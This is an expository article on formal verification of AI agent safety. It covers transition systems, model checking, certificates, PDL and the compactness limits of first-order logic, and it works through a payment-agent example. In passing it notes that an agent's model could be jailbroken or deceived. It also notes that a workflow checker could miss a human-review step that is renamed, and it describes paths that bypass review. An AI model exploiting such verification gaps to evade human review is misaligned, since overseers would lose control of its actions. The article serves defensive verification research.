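# Can a finite proof certify that an AI agent never reaches an unsafe state?

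## What it means to certify that an agent never reaches an unsafe state

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Engineers have long used it on hardware and network protocols, and researchers are now trying to apply it to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 onwards on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. Proof is most appealing where harm is permanent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses the example of a wired payment, which nobody can recall, to explain why some actions need a guarantee in advance.

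A proof that an agent never reaches an unsafe state must cover runs of any length, whether ten steps or ten million, yet the proof itself must be finite. Dantas and colleagues judge that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings, but that open-ended plans of 50 to 500 or more actions are out of reach. However, a proof about runs of every length does not have to check the steps one at a time.

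### States, steps and agents

A *state* is a description of a system at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. A *step* is a single move from one state to another. A *transition system* consists of a set of states, one or more *start states*, and a step relation, which specifies which states can follow which. A state is *reachable* if a finite chain of zero or more steps leads to it from a start state. Someone also has to mark certain states as *unsafe*, which is a judgement about the application rather than a matter of mathematics. The *safety claim* is that no unsafe state is reachable, however many steps the system takes.

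Modeling an agent as a transition system requires care, mostly in deciding what the state includes. A language model works from the text in its context window. When the model outputs a tool request, the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the window. Agents also rely on memory that outlasts any one window, and *Memorix* (2026) lists file snapshots, generated patches and old tool outputs among the things that agents re-read in later sessions. The state should include both the window and this memory, because both can affect what the agent does next. It should also include the part of the world that the tools read or change. In *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for verified agent planning, each tool call takes the environment to a successor state, or leaves it unchanged if the tool only reads.

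*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) defines an "agentic machine" as a set of states and two functions. The prompt function turns the current state into text for the model. The harness function takes the current state and the model's reply and returns the next state, unless the machine halts or gets stuck in an endless computation. These functions determine the step relation, in which state y can follow state x if the model could give some reply for which the harness function returns y. If a tool's results can vary, as with a web search, each possible result adds a branch.

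A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and nobody can write down a rule for which answer it will give. A transition system can represent this by allowing a state to have many successors. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the model as a procedure with no body, whose answer may be any action of the permitted type, and requires a proof to work for all of those answers. A safety claim proved this way still holds if the model is replaced or jailbroken, as long as the model can act only through the permitted actions. However, an agent counts as unsafe under this method if only the model's good judgement keeps it from reaching an unsafe state.

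Some rules concern the order of events. In *Soteria*, for example, an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it. A state that lists only the current bookings does not show whether the agent broke this rule. An enlarged state can record whether the agent has looked up each reservation and include a flag that is set if the agent ever cancels one without looking it up first. The unsafe states are those in which the flag is set.

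There is also reason to keep the state small. Baheri and Wei observe that the natural state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript, which can grow without bound. They replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access. This makes the system far easier to analyse, but the analysis is reliable only if the facts are well chosen.

### The payment agent

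The payment agent is a deliberately small example. It pays invoices, and it must never make more payments than a manager has approved. Its state consists of three whole-number counters:

- a, the approvals granted so far
- t, the approvals not yet used
- p, the payments made so far

The agent starts at a = t = p = 0 and has two kinds of step. "Approve" adds 1 to a and 1 to t. "Pay" is possible only when t is above 0, and it subtracts 1 from t and adds 1 to p. A state is unsafe when p exceeds a. Here is one run of five steps.

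| Step | Action | a | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | approve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | approve | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | pay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | approve | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | pay | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The run ends in the state (3, 1, 2), with two payments against three approvals, and every state along the way is safe. From there the agent could pay again, reaching (3, 0, 3), where "pay" is no longer possible until another approval arrives. The language model inside this agent might read emails, compare invoices or be deceived by a fraudulent supplier. The counters leave out these details, and the agent is free to take either step whenever the rules allow it. If the model outputs a payment request when t is 0, the software refuses it. The reachable states are the same whether a refusal counts as no step or as a step that changes nothing.

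The set of states includes unsafe states such as (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The safety claim is that no chain of steps from (0, 0, 0) leads to any unsafe state.

Step(x, y) means that state y can follow state x in one step. The star is standard notation for a chain of steps, so Step∗(x, y) means that zero or more steps lead from x to y. Step∗ relates (0, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 2), as the table shows, but Step does not, because no single step connects them. Mathematicians call Step∗ the reflexive *transitive closure* of Step (simply the transitive closure from here on). They define it as the smallest relation that contains Step, relates every state to itself, and is transitive, meaning that if it relates x to y and y to z, it also relates x to z. The definition needs the word "smallest" because the relation that holds between any two states also meets those three conditions, and it would make every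 unsafe state reachable.

### Finite violations, unlimited safety

Suppose a programmer forgets the subtraction, so that "pay" leaves t unchanged. Then the sequence approve, pay, pay leads from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2). The agent has now made two payments on one approval. Anyone can check these three steps by hand, and nothing the agent does afterwards undoes the violation.

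Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this feature the definition of a safety property. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its final state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. For the payment agent, the relevant set P contains the sequences in which p never exceeds a. Their condition is that every execution σ outside P has some finite beginning, say its first i states, that no continuation can rescue:

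if σ ∉ P, then for some i, every continuation β gives σᵢβ ∉ P,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. They contrast this with liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. "The agent eventually makes a payment" is one of these. After a thousand approvals and no payment, the next step could still be a payment, so no finite stretch of behaviour refutes it.

Every unsafe agent therefore has a finite run that proves it unsafe, but no finite collection of runs can prove an agent safe in the same way. The correct payment agent has 10 different runs of five steps, 184,756 of twenty steps, and about 10²⁹ of a hundred. Many of them end in the same state, so a program that merges duplicates can cover every run of up to a hundred steps by inspecting only 2,601 states. It will find no unsafe state among them, but "approve" is always available, so every step from 101 on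 can reach new states.

In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) describes facing a similar problem in the 1970s with algorithms in which several processes run at once. The operations could occur in an enormous number of orders, so Lamport concluded that only a proof could ensure that an algorithm worked.

### Logic, proofs and certificates

A proof needs a language with exact rules, and the usual starting point is *first-order logic*. Its formulas combine variables, names, and symbols for functions and relations, using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and two quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists". The quantifiers range only over individual elements (here, numbers or states), not over sets or finite sequences of elements.

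The payment agent's step relation fits into this language without trouble. A step leads from (a, t, p) to (a′, t′, p′) when

- a′ = a + 1, t′ = t + 1 and p′ = p, or
- t > 0, a′ = a, t′ = t − 1 and p′ = p + 1.

A formula can also express "state y comes two steps after state x" as "there exists a state z such that Step(x, z) and Step(z, y)." Three steps need two intermediate states, and the same method works for any fixed number of steps. Extending it to "some number of steps" would require an "or" with infinitely many parts, but formulas are finite. This rules out the obvious formula but does not yet show that no other formula would work.

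*Axioms* are sentences that a reasoner takes as given. A *model* of the axioms, in the logician's sense and not the machine-learning one, is a structure in which all of them are true. A structure is a collection of elements together with a meaning for each symbol. A sentence *follows from* the axioms if it is true in every one of their models, including those that nobody had in mind.

Unintended models matter a great deal for reachability. Suppose someone introduces a relation symbol R to stand for Step∗, with axioms saying that R contains Step, relates every state to itself, and is transitive. In the intended model, R does not lead from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), since the first step must be an approval and a never decreases afterwards. But the axioms also hold if R relates every state to every state, and in that model R does lead from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). So the axioms do not imply that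 (0, 0, 1) is unreachable, although this is true of the agent. *Simulating reachability using first-order logic* (2009) presents a way to narrow this gap. First-order theorem provers cannot handle transitive closure itself, so the method replaces it with an ordinary symbol and adds further axioms that are true of the real closure.

A *finitary proof system* is one whose proofs are finite objects that an algorithm can check. In a typical system, a proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The system is *sound* if it proves only true claims; in ordinary logic, this means that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is *complete* if it proves everything that follows from the premises. First-order logic has finitary systems that are both sound and complete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000)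 sets one out in full. Completeness guarantees a proof of any sentence that is true in all models of the axioms, but it doesn't guarantee a proof of a sentence, such as R above, that is true of the payment agent and false in another model of the axioms.

A *certificate* is a finite object that establishes a safety claim and that a terminating algorithm can check. A proof in a sound finitary system qualifies, provided its axioms are true of the agent. A log of ten thousand clean runs is also finite and easy to check, but it generally does not qualify because it does not show that other runs are safe. A certificate may be arbitrarily hard to find. A mathematician, a search program or a language model may produce it, even by guessing, and the check is equally reliable in each case.

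Other researchers use the word more loosely. Baheri and Wei's certificate is an upper bound on the probability that an agent does something unsafe within a fixed number of steps. They calculate the bound from logged data, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Such a bound can be useful, particularly where nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves, but it differs from a proof that no chain of steps, of any length, ends in an unsafe state.

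### Three questions in one

"Can a finite proof show that an agent is safe?" sounds like a single question, and people who discuss it often slide between three.

1. **Can the logic express reachability?** This asks for a formula that holds, in every model, of exactly those pairs of states that a finite chain of steps connects. The answer depends on the logic. Hashimoto, Găină and Ţuţu (2024), in *Forcing, Transition Algebras, and Calculi*, for instance, extend first-order logic by building the star into the language.
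2. **Is there a finitary system that proves every true safety claim?** The system would have to be sound, and it would have to cope with every agent that anyone could program.
3. **Does this agent's safety claim have a proof?** Only one transition system is at stake, and whoever writes the proof can exploit anything that is special about it.

First-order logic cannot express reachability, and no sound finitary system proves every true safety claim. But the payment agent's safety claim has a proof only a few lines long.

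## An agent workflow with finitely many states

Suppose the company allows at most ten approvals. The payment agent can then take the "approve" step only while a is below 10, and each counter needs only the values 0 to 10. That leaves 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 conceivable states, 605 of them unsafe. A computer can settle the safety claim by finding every reachable state and checking whether it is unsafe. This is the simplest form of *model checking*, in which a program exhaustively explores a finite model of a system and reports either that a property holds or that some run breaks it.

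The search keeps a list of states that starts with only (0, 0, 0). In each round it computes which states can follow the newest entries and adds any that are not already on the list.

| Round | New states | Length of list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 3, 0), (2, 1, 1) | 6 |
| 4 | (4, 4, 0), (3, 2, 1), (2, 0, 2) | 9 |
| … | … | … |
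| 10 | six states | 36 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | (10, 0, 10) | 66 |
| 21 | none | 66 |

Round 21 adds no new states, so the search ends. Every approval is either unused or spent, so t + p = a in every state the search found, and 66 pairs of values for t and p have a sum of at most 10. None of the 66 states is unsafe.

This agent has to stop after ten approvals and ten payments, but the search would work even if runs never ended. If we added a "new month" step from (10, 0, 10) back to (0, 0, 0), runs could go on forever, and the search would still end with the same 66 states.

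The finished list is a certificate. To check it, a program confirms that (0, 0, 0) is on the list, that every step from a listed state ends in a listed state, and that no listed state is unsafe. For the agent without "new month", the program looks up 110 steps. Every run starts on the list and no step leaves it, so no run reaches an unsafe state. If someone deletes (3, 1, 2), the check fails, because "pay" leads there from (3, 2, 1). The list may also contain unreachable states, as long as they pass the same tests.

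### When the list gets too long

Five independent copies of the agent have 66⁵ joint states, or 1,252,332,576, because each state of one copy can occur alongside every state of the others. Twenty copies have about 2 × 10³⁶. This growth, known as *state explosion*, is the main practical obstacle to model checking.

If the copies never interact, checking one of them is enough. Agents that share a budget or pass each other messages are harder to check separately. Dantas and colleagues note that model checking becomes PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of interacting components rather than one finished transition system. Every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can decide some questions about finite systems, such as whether a group of agents can force an outcome when they remember everything they have seen but cannot see each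 other's internal state. Plain safety claims remain decidable, meaning that an algorithm always reaches the right answer eventually.

*Symbolic* model checking works on sets of states rather than one state at a time. Four bits can hold a counter from 0 to 10, so five agents need 60 bits, and a set of joint states becomes a function that returns 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a model checker that stores these functions as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit at a time and store repeated parts only once. A diagram for five independent payment agents can test the first agent's bits, then the second's, and so on, which makes it roughly five times as large as the diagram for one agent. A few operations on diagrams compute the predecessors of a set, meaning every state that can lead into it in one step. The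 search starts from the unsafe states, adds predecessors until it finds no new ones, and then checks whether the result includes a start state. Some sets have no small diagram, however, and for those the state explosion returns.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

Model checkers are complicated programs and contain bugs, so in 2024 the Hardware Model Checking Competition required a certificate with every answer. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this requirement. For an unsafe circuit, the certificate is a run that ends in a bad state, which a simulator replays. For a safe circuit, the certificate is a second circuit, called a witness, with its own safety property.

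Five checks connect the witness to the original circuit:

1. Every start state of the original matches a start state of the witness.
2. The witness can match every step of the original.
3. Wherever the witness's property holds, the original's property holds too.
4. The witness's property holds at the start.
5. Every step of the witness preserves that property.

An *inductive invariant* is a condition that is true at the start, is preserved by every step and excludes all unsafe states. Each of the five checks concerns a single state or a single step, however long the runs are. A SAT solver, which decides whether any setting of the bits makes a formula true, can carry them out. The certificate can be much smaller than the set of states it covers. For the five payment agents, five equations of the form t + p = a, together with the cap, describe all 1.25 billion joint states.

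In the competition, witness circuits were typically 1.74 times the size of the original circuit, and checking certificates added 34% to the running time of the winner, ric3. Even with that time included, ric3 solved 242 of the 319 problems within an hour, against 227 for the previous champion, abc, which produces no certificates. Of the 1,536 certificates, 44 were invalid, including eight supposed counterexamples for circuits that other model checkers had proved safe. In testing before the competition, every entrant's program had produced invalid certificates at first. Users still have to trust the checking program and the SAT solver it calls, and Froleyks and colleagues say that a fully verified checker remains a goal.

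In the following edition of the competition, known as HWMCC, the organisers kept the requirement for circuits described bit by bit. Certificates for liveness properties are less settled. In *Certifying rlive*, Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) turn the output of one liveness algorithm into proofs that the theorem prover PVS can check. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes how to train neural networks as certificates for hardware designs.

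Czerner and colleagues point out that certificates of safety must be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that equality, which would give every unsatisfiable Boolean formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Their alternative is an exchange between two programs, a prover and a verifier. The prover sends a record of the diagram operations it performed. The verifier translates the functions into polynomials, so that "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and requests their values at random points, where a false claim is very likely to show. This lets it check the operations without repeating them. In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes, the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. That is low enough for most purposes, but a certificate in the strict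 sense leaves no such chance. The model checker also ran almost six times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker.

### Turning an LLM agent into a finite model

Unlike a circuit, which is already finite, an LLM agent becomes a manageable finite system only after someone decides what to leave out. Dantas and colleagues describe two ways to do this with a Kripke structure, a finite transition system whose states carry labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

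One approach is to have a language model translate a plan into the structure. In a study by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 judged whether plans conformed to their specifications with an F1 score of 96.3%, but nobody verified that the structures it generated meant the same as the plans. On a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but a model checker still can't detect that a well-formed structure describes the wrong plan.

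The other approach fixes the states and transitions in advance. AgentVerify, one of the systems in the survey, places the language model inside a hand-designed finite-state machine and lets it choose any available transition. This avoids the translation problem but limits the agent to transitions the designer foresaw.

Developers already build many agents as finite workflow graphs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four popular frameworks. The nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and the edges show which step can come next. To check whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human review, Agentproof deletes all human-review nodes and searches from the entry point. If the search still reaches the tool, some path bypasses review.

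To check rules about the order of events, Agentproof compiles each rule into a small automaton and searches over pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state. The automaton keeps track of earlier events, like the flag that recorded whether an agent had looked up a reservation. The largest search in the evaluation involved 24 pairs, fewer than the capped payment agent's 66 states. That search found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. Of the 18 test workflows, Agentproof found that five had structural defects such as dead ends and ten lacked human review. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and included known faults, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such defects are in deployed agents.

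The guarantee covers the graph, and several things can separate the graph from the agent:

- **Data.** The graph has no counters. In a graph of the payment agent, "pay" could follow "pay" whatever the value of t, and none of Agentproof's rule forms keeps a balance of approvals against payments. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms as the price of covering every path.
- **Node types.** In one framework, LangGraph, Agentproof recognises human review by looking for "human" in a node's name. It would miss a review step called "manager_signoff", and it would presumably accept an automated step called "humanize_text" as a review.
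- **Changes at run time.** Some frameworks let an agent add steps while it runs, and the result then no longer applies unless someone checks the new graph.
- **The rule itself.** One sample rule requires that approval follow deployment. Its automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment occurs before an approval, so a run with a single unapproved deployment passes. The promise that approval will eventually come is a liveness property, so the automaton has to substitute something that a finite run can refute.

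*Lean4Agent* (2026) includes some of the meaning that a bare graph omits by giving each workflow step preconditions and postconditions. The verifier confirms that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need. But it assumes, without proof, that the language model can meet a step's postconditions when the step's preconditions hold, for example by outputting a valid invoice number. Moon and Varshney's method, by contrast, assumes nothing about the model's answer beyond its type.

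Static checks need a finite graph that is fixed in advance. Dantas and colleagues regard this as the basic limitation of such checks, because most deployed agents make up their plans as they go. Some researchers instead estimate a finite model from logged runs, which gives probabilities rather than proofs.

### A logic with the star and finite proofs

So far each search has settled a claim about one finite system. Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) can express claims about all systems of a given kind, and its language includes the star. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* describes it as a logic for reasoning about propositional properties of programs, meaning properties built from yes-or-no facts.

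PDL combines basic programs into larger ones. "α ; β" means α followed by β, "α ∪ β" means a choice between them, and "α∗" means α repeated any finite number of times, including zero. The formula [α]q is true in a state if q holds after every possible run of α from there. The payment agent's safety claim is therefore

[(approve ∪ pay)∗] safe,

evaluated at the start state. Docherty and Rowe (2019), in *A Non-wellfounded, Labelled Proof System for Propositional Dynamic Logic*, define the star as the union of all finite repetitions, so it matches Step∗ exactly. Because the capped agent's counters have finitely many values, yes-or-no facts can describe them, and one long formula can state that an agent following these rules is safe.

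This ability to talk about repetition costs PDL a property called *compactness*. A logic is compact if a set of sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. Consider this infinite set:

¬[α∗]q, q, [α]q, [α ; α]q, [α ; α ; α]q, …

The first formula means that q fails after some finite number of steps. The others mean that q holds after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, so no model satisfies all the formulas together. But any finite selection of them requires q to hold only up to some step k, so a chain of k + 1 steps with q false only at the end satisfies it.

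The formulas q, [α]q, [α ; α]q and so on together imply [α∗]q, but no finite number of them does, and a finite proof can use only finitely many. A system is *strongly complete* if it proves everything that follows from any set of premises, even an infinite one. No sound finitary system for PDL can therefore be strongly complete. Renardel de Lavalette, Kooi and Verbrugge obtain strong completeness by allowing a rule with infinitely many premises.

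*Weak completeness* asks only for a proof of each single formula that is true in all models. PDL has finitary systems that achieve this, and Docherty and Rowe give one. The standard axioms include a principle of induction:

(q ∧ [α∗](q → [α]q)) → [α∗]q.

In words, if q holds now, and one more run of α preserves q in every state that repeated runs of α can reach, then q holds in all of those states. This single finite formula covers every number of repetitions.

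Finite proofs are enough here because PDL formulas have small models. Ben-Ari, Halpern and Pnueli, in *Finite Models for Deterministic Propositional Dynamic Logic*, credit Fischer and Ladner with showing that every formula with a model has a finite one. A formula of n symbols needs at most 2ⁿ states. An algorithm can therefore check whether a formula is true in all models by searching every model up to the relevant size for one in which it fails. If there is none, the record of the search is a finite proof, although a very long one. So the failure of compactness rules out finite proofs from some infinite sets of premises, but does not by itself rule out a finite proof of any single claim.

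### Agents of every finite size

An engineer may want to know that payment agents are safe under any cap, or that a protocol works for any number of agents. An algorithm can answer the question for each fixed cap or number of agents, although for some bounded programs every algorithm is slow. Checking every value one by one would never finish, because there are infinitely many.

When such general claims are written in first-order logic, every one that is true in all structures has a finite proof. An engineer who cares only about finite systems also wants to prove claims that are true in all *finite* structures but false in some infinite ones. One example is "if the function f never sends two elements to the same place, then every element is the image of some element". This is true of any finite collection, but it fails for the whole numbers when f adds 1, since nothing maps to 0.

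Leaving out infinite structures makes truth harder to establish. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that, for any vocabulary with at least one two-place relation symbol, no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures.

The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape.

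1. For each machine M, write a sentence φ that describes a complete halting run. The elements of the structure, arranged in order, serve both as moments in time and as positions on the tape. Relations record which symbol is in each position at each moment, where the machine is reading, and what internal state it is in. The sentence requires that the tape start blank, that each moment follow from the one before by M's rules, and that M halt at some moment.
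2. If M halts, its run uses finitely many moments and positions, so φ has a finite model. If M never halts, φ has none.
3. An algorithm can list every sentence that has a finite model, by going through all finite structures and testing sentences in each.
4. Suppose another algorithm could list every sentence true in all finite structures. Run both lists side by side. If M halts, φ appears on the first list, and if it does not, "not φ" appears on the second. Either way the answer arrives after a finite wait, which would solve the halting problem.

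The sentence φ does not need the star because the structure contains the whole run, with its moments as elements.

To apply the theorem to agents, let agent n simulate M for at most n steps, and call a state unsafe if M has halted. Each agent is finite, so running it settles whether it is safe. All the agents are safe exactly when M never halts. If a sound finitary system could prove this for every M that never halts, it would also solve the halting problem, because one could run M while listing the system's proofs until either M halted or a proof of safety appeared. So for every sound finitary system, there is a family of safe agents, each easy to certify on its own, for which the system has no proof that covers every n.

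PDL avoids this difficulty because a formula's length limits the size of the models that need to be considered. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that first-order logic has no such computable limit. Particular families of agents can still be easy to verify. Capped payment agents, for example, are safe whether the cap is 10 or 10 million, because unused and spent approvals add up to the approvals granted.

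## A payment agent without upper bound: what first-order axioms cannot say

Without the cap on approvals, the payment agent has infinitely many reachable states, so a finite proof has to describe them all at once. First-order logic can express any fixed number of steps, but it cannot express "some finite number of steps". This limits the statement that an agent is unsafe more severely than the statement that it is safe.

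Three relation symbols are enough to set up the problem. Start(x) means that x is a start state, Unsafe(x) means that x is unsafe, and Step(x, y) has its usual meaning. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and", the following sentences express that a chain of exactly one, two or three steps ends in an unsafe state:

U₁: ∃x ∃y (Start(x) ∧ Step(x, y) ∧ Unsafe(y))

U₂: ∃x ∃y ∃z (Start(x) ∧ Step(x, y) ∧ Step(y, z) ∧ Unsafe(z))

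U₃: ∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (Start(x) ∧ Step(x, y) ∧ Step(y, z) ∧ Step(z, w) ∧ Unsafe(w))

U₀ covers the case in which a start state is unsafe, and the pattern continues for every n. For the faulty payment agent, which omits the subtraction, U₁ and U₂ are false and U₃ is true, because the sequence approve, pay, pay is a violation. For the correct agent, every Uₙ is false.

### Two proofs by compactness

Unlike PDL, first-order logic is compact, which follows from completeness. If a set of sentences has no model, then a contradiction follows from it, since no model makes the premises true and the contradiction false. By completeness, the contradiction has a proof from those premises. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of them, and by soundness the premises it uses have no model.

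Both proofs use the same family of test structures. The structure Fₖ is a chain of states s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ, where s₀ is the only start state and sₖ is the only unsafe one. Fₖ resembles an agent with a bug that appears at step k. The sentence Uₖ is true in Fₖ, and every other Uₙ is false there.

**No single sentence expresses safety.** The infinite list "not U₀", "not U₁", "not U₂" and so on does, because its sentences all hold in a structure exactly when no unsafe state is reachable. Suppose that one sentence φ also held in exactly those structures.

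1. Consider the set that contains "not φ" together with the whole infinite list.
2. Pick any finite part of this set, and let k be larger than every n for which "not Uₙ" is in that part. The structure Fₖ has a reachable unsafe state, so "not φ" is true in it. It reaches that state only at step k, so the selected sentences "not Uₙ" are true as well.
3. Every finite part therefore has a model, and by compactness the whole set has a model M.
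4. In M every Uₙ is false, so no unsafe state is reachable and φ must be true. But M also satisfies "not φ", which is impossible.

A finite list of sentences fares no better, because joining its members with "and" turns it into a single sentence.

**No set of first-order sentences defines unsafety.** Suppose a set T, finite or infinite, had as its models exactly the structures in which some unsafe state is reachable.

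1. Add "not U₀", "not U₁", "not U₂" and so on to T.
2. Any finite part of the enlarged set is true in Fₖ for a large enough k. Fₖ satisfies all of T because it has a reachable unsafe state, and it satisfies the selected sentences "not Uₙ" because that state is so far away.
3. By compactness, some structure M satisfies the whole enlarged set.
4. Since M satisfies T, a chain of some number m of steps leads to an unsafe state, so Uₘ is true. But M also satisfies "not Uₘ".

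An infinite set of first-order sentences can express safety, but no set of them can express unsafety. A structure is a model of a set of sentences only if *all* of them are true in it, so an infinite set works like an infinite "and". Safety has that form because it means that the agent does not reach an unsafe state in zero steps, and not in one, and not in two, and so on. Unsafety is an infinite "or", since the agent may reach an unsafe state after any number of steps. People often summarise these results as "reachability is not first-order axiomatisable", which hides the difference between them.

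This is consistent with Alpern and Schneider's definition, under which finite evidence can establish a violation. If U₃ is true of a particular agent, for example, that agent is unsafe. But no set of first-order axioms defines the general property of eventually reaching an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of steps. If every model of some first-order axioms is unsafe, then there is a single k such that all of them reach an unsafe state within k steps. Otherwise the axioms would be consistent with every finite set of the sentences "not Uₙ", and by compactness they would have a safe model.

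Both proofs are about definitions that have to work in every structure, but reachability may be easy to define in one particular structure. On the ordinary whole numbers, the payment agent's reachable states are exactly those with t + p = a, since a approvals followed by p payments lead to any such state. For other programs, a more general method uses Gödel's encoding of finite sequences of numbers, which needs only addition and multiplication. With it, a formula of arithmetic can express "some number encodes a chain of steps from x to y". This formula is correct for the ordinary numbers, but arithmetic axioms have other models, in which it can also be satisfied by chains whose length is not an ordinary number.

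### States at infinite distance

Compactness guarantees that such extra models exist without showing what they look like. For the structures Fₖ, this is one:

s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → …        … → e₂ → e₁ → e₀

Here s₀ is the only start state and e₀ is the only unsafe one. Every state except e₀ has exactly one successor, and every state except s₀ has exactly one predecessor, just as in Fₖ. Any first-order sentence about Start, Step and Unsafe that is true in all sufficiently long chains Fₖ is also true here. Yet no finite number of steps leads from s₀ to e₀.

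The payment agent's counters can go wrong in a similar way. If we take as axioms every first-order truth about the ordinary whole numbers with addition, multiplication and order, we can add a new name c and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these sentences hold if c names a large enough ordinary number, so by compactness some model satisfies the axioms and all the new sentences, and in that model c is greater than every ordinary number.

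Cousot (2026), in *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics*, credits the discovery of such models to Thoralf Skolem and gives a simple example for arithmetic with only "add 1". A second line of numbers, with no first or last member, follows 0, 1, 2, …. If the language also has addition, there must be many such lines, because if c is on the second line, c + c is infinitely far above it.

In a model of this kind, the payment agent has a state (c, c, 0), with c approvals and no payments, that no finite number of approvals can produce. Undoing approvals one at a time leads back through (c − 1, c − 1, 0) and (c − 2, c − 2, 0) but never to (0, 0, 0). The model also contains the state (c, 0, c + 1), which is unsafe because payments outnumber approvals.

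These states cause trouble only when someone introduces a symbol R for Step∗ and describes it too loosely. The earlier axioms, which only made R a transitive relation that contains Step and relates every state to itself, were too weak. Two stricter ones look more promising:

- **First step.** R(x, y) holds exactly when x = y or some step leads from x to a state z with R(z, y).
- **Last step.** R(x, y) holds exactly when x = y or there is a state z such that R(x, z) holds and a step leads from z to y.

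For the payment agent, the first-step axiom excludes very little. Even an R that relates every state to every state satisfies it, because "Approve" is always possible and so a suitable z always exists. The last-step axiom excludes much more. Every step raises a + p by 1, so on the ordinary numbers a path traced backwards from y must end after at most a + p steps, and R has to be the real Step∗.

With c available, the backward trace need not end. Let R(x, y) hold if a finite chain of steps leads from x to y, or if the number of payments in y is greater than every ordinary number. Each state y of the second kind has a predecessor with one fewer payment and one more unused approval, and its number of payments is still greater than every ordinary number. So both axioms hold, R is transitive, and all the first-order truths about ordinary numbers remain true. But R also relates (0, 0, 0) to the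 unsafe state (c, 0, c + 1). So no sound proof can derive the payment agent's safety from these axioms, even though they include every first-order truth about ordinary numbers.

*Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* (2026) calls a non-standard model "rogue" if some first-order sentence has a different truth value in it than in the intended model. Some axioms for data types are complete on their own, so all their models, including the non-standard ones, satisfy the same sentences and none is rogue. Rogue models can still appear when those axioms are combined with axioms for additional function symbols. The same happens with the payment agent, where the arithmetic axioms are complete on their own and the rogue model appears when the new symbol R is added.

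By contrast, suppose the axioms include every first-order sentence that is true of the payment agent when R is the real Step∗. Compactness still gives a model in which R leads from (0, 0, 0) to (c, c, 0), although no finite chain of steps connects them, so R is still not the real Step∗ there. But "R leads from no start state to an unsafe state" is now one of the axioms, so it holds in this model too.

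Cousot also finds harmless extra models in Hoare logic, a standard system for proving that if a condition P holds before a program runs, and the program finishes, then a condition Q holds afterwards. The logic's rule for loops relies on a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. Cousot's example is a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x is below 0. An ordinary run starts at a number such as −3 and counts up to 0. The condition x ≤ 0 satisfies the loop rule, but it also fits a "run" …, −2, −1, 0 that has no beginning, which the logic does not exclude.

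Cousot proves that the same Hoare-logic statements are valid with or without such runs. The proof depends on a definition of validity that ignores whatever happens infinitely far from the end of a run. Cousot also gives conditions, based on counting passes through the loop, that exclude the unwanted runs. Ordinary runs always meet these conditions, so existing Hoare-logic proofs need no changes.

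### Finite models and generated models

First-order logic cannot express finiteness either, for the same reason. For each n, a sentence Bₙ expresses "there are at least n elements". B₃, for example, is ∃x ∃y ∃z (x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z). Suppose a set T had exactly the finite structures as its models. Every finite subset of T ∪ {B₁, B₂, B₃, …} has a model, because any large enough finite structure satisfies it. By compactness, the whole set has a model. This model satisfies T, so it must be finite, but it also has at least n elements for every n, which is a contradiction. As with safety, the opposite property is easier to express. The infinite list B₁, B₂, B₃, … expresses infinity, though no single sentence does.

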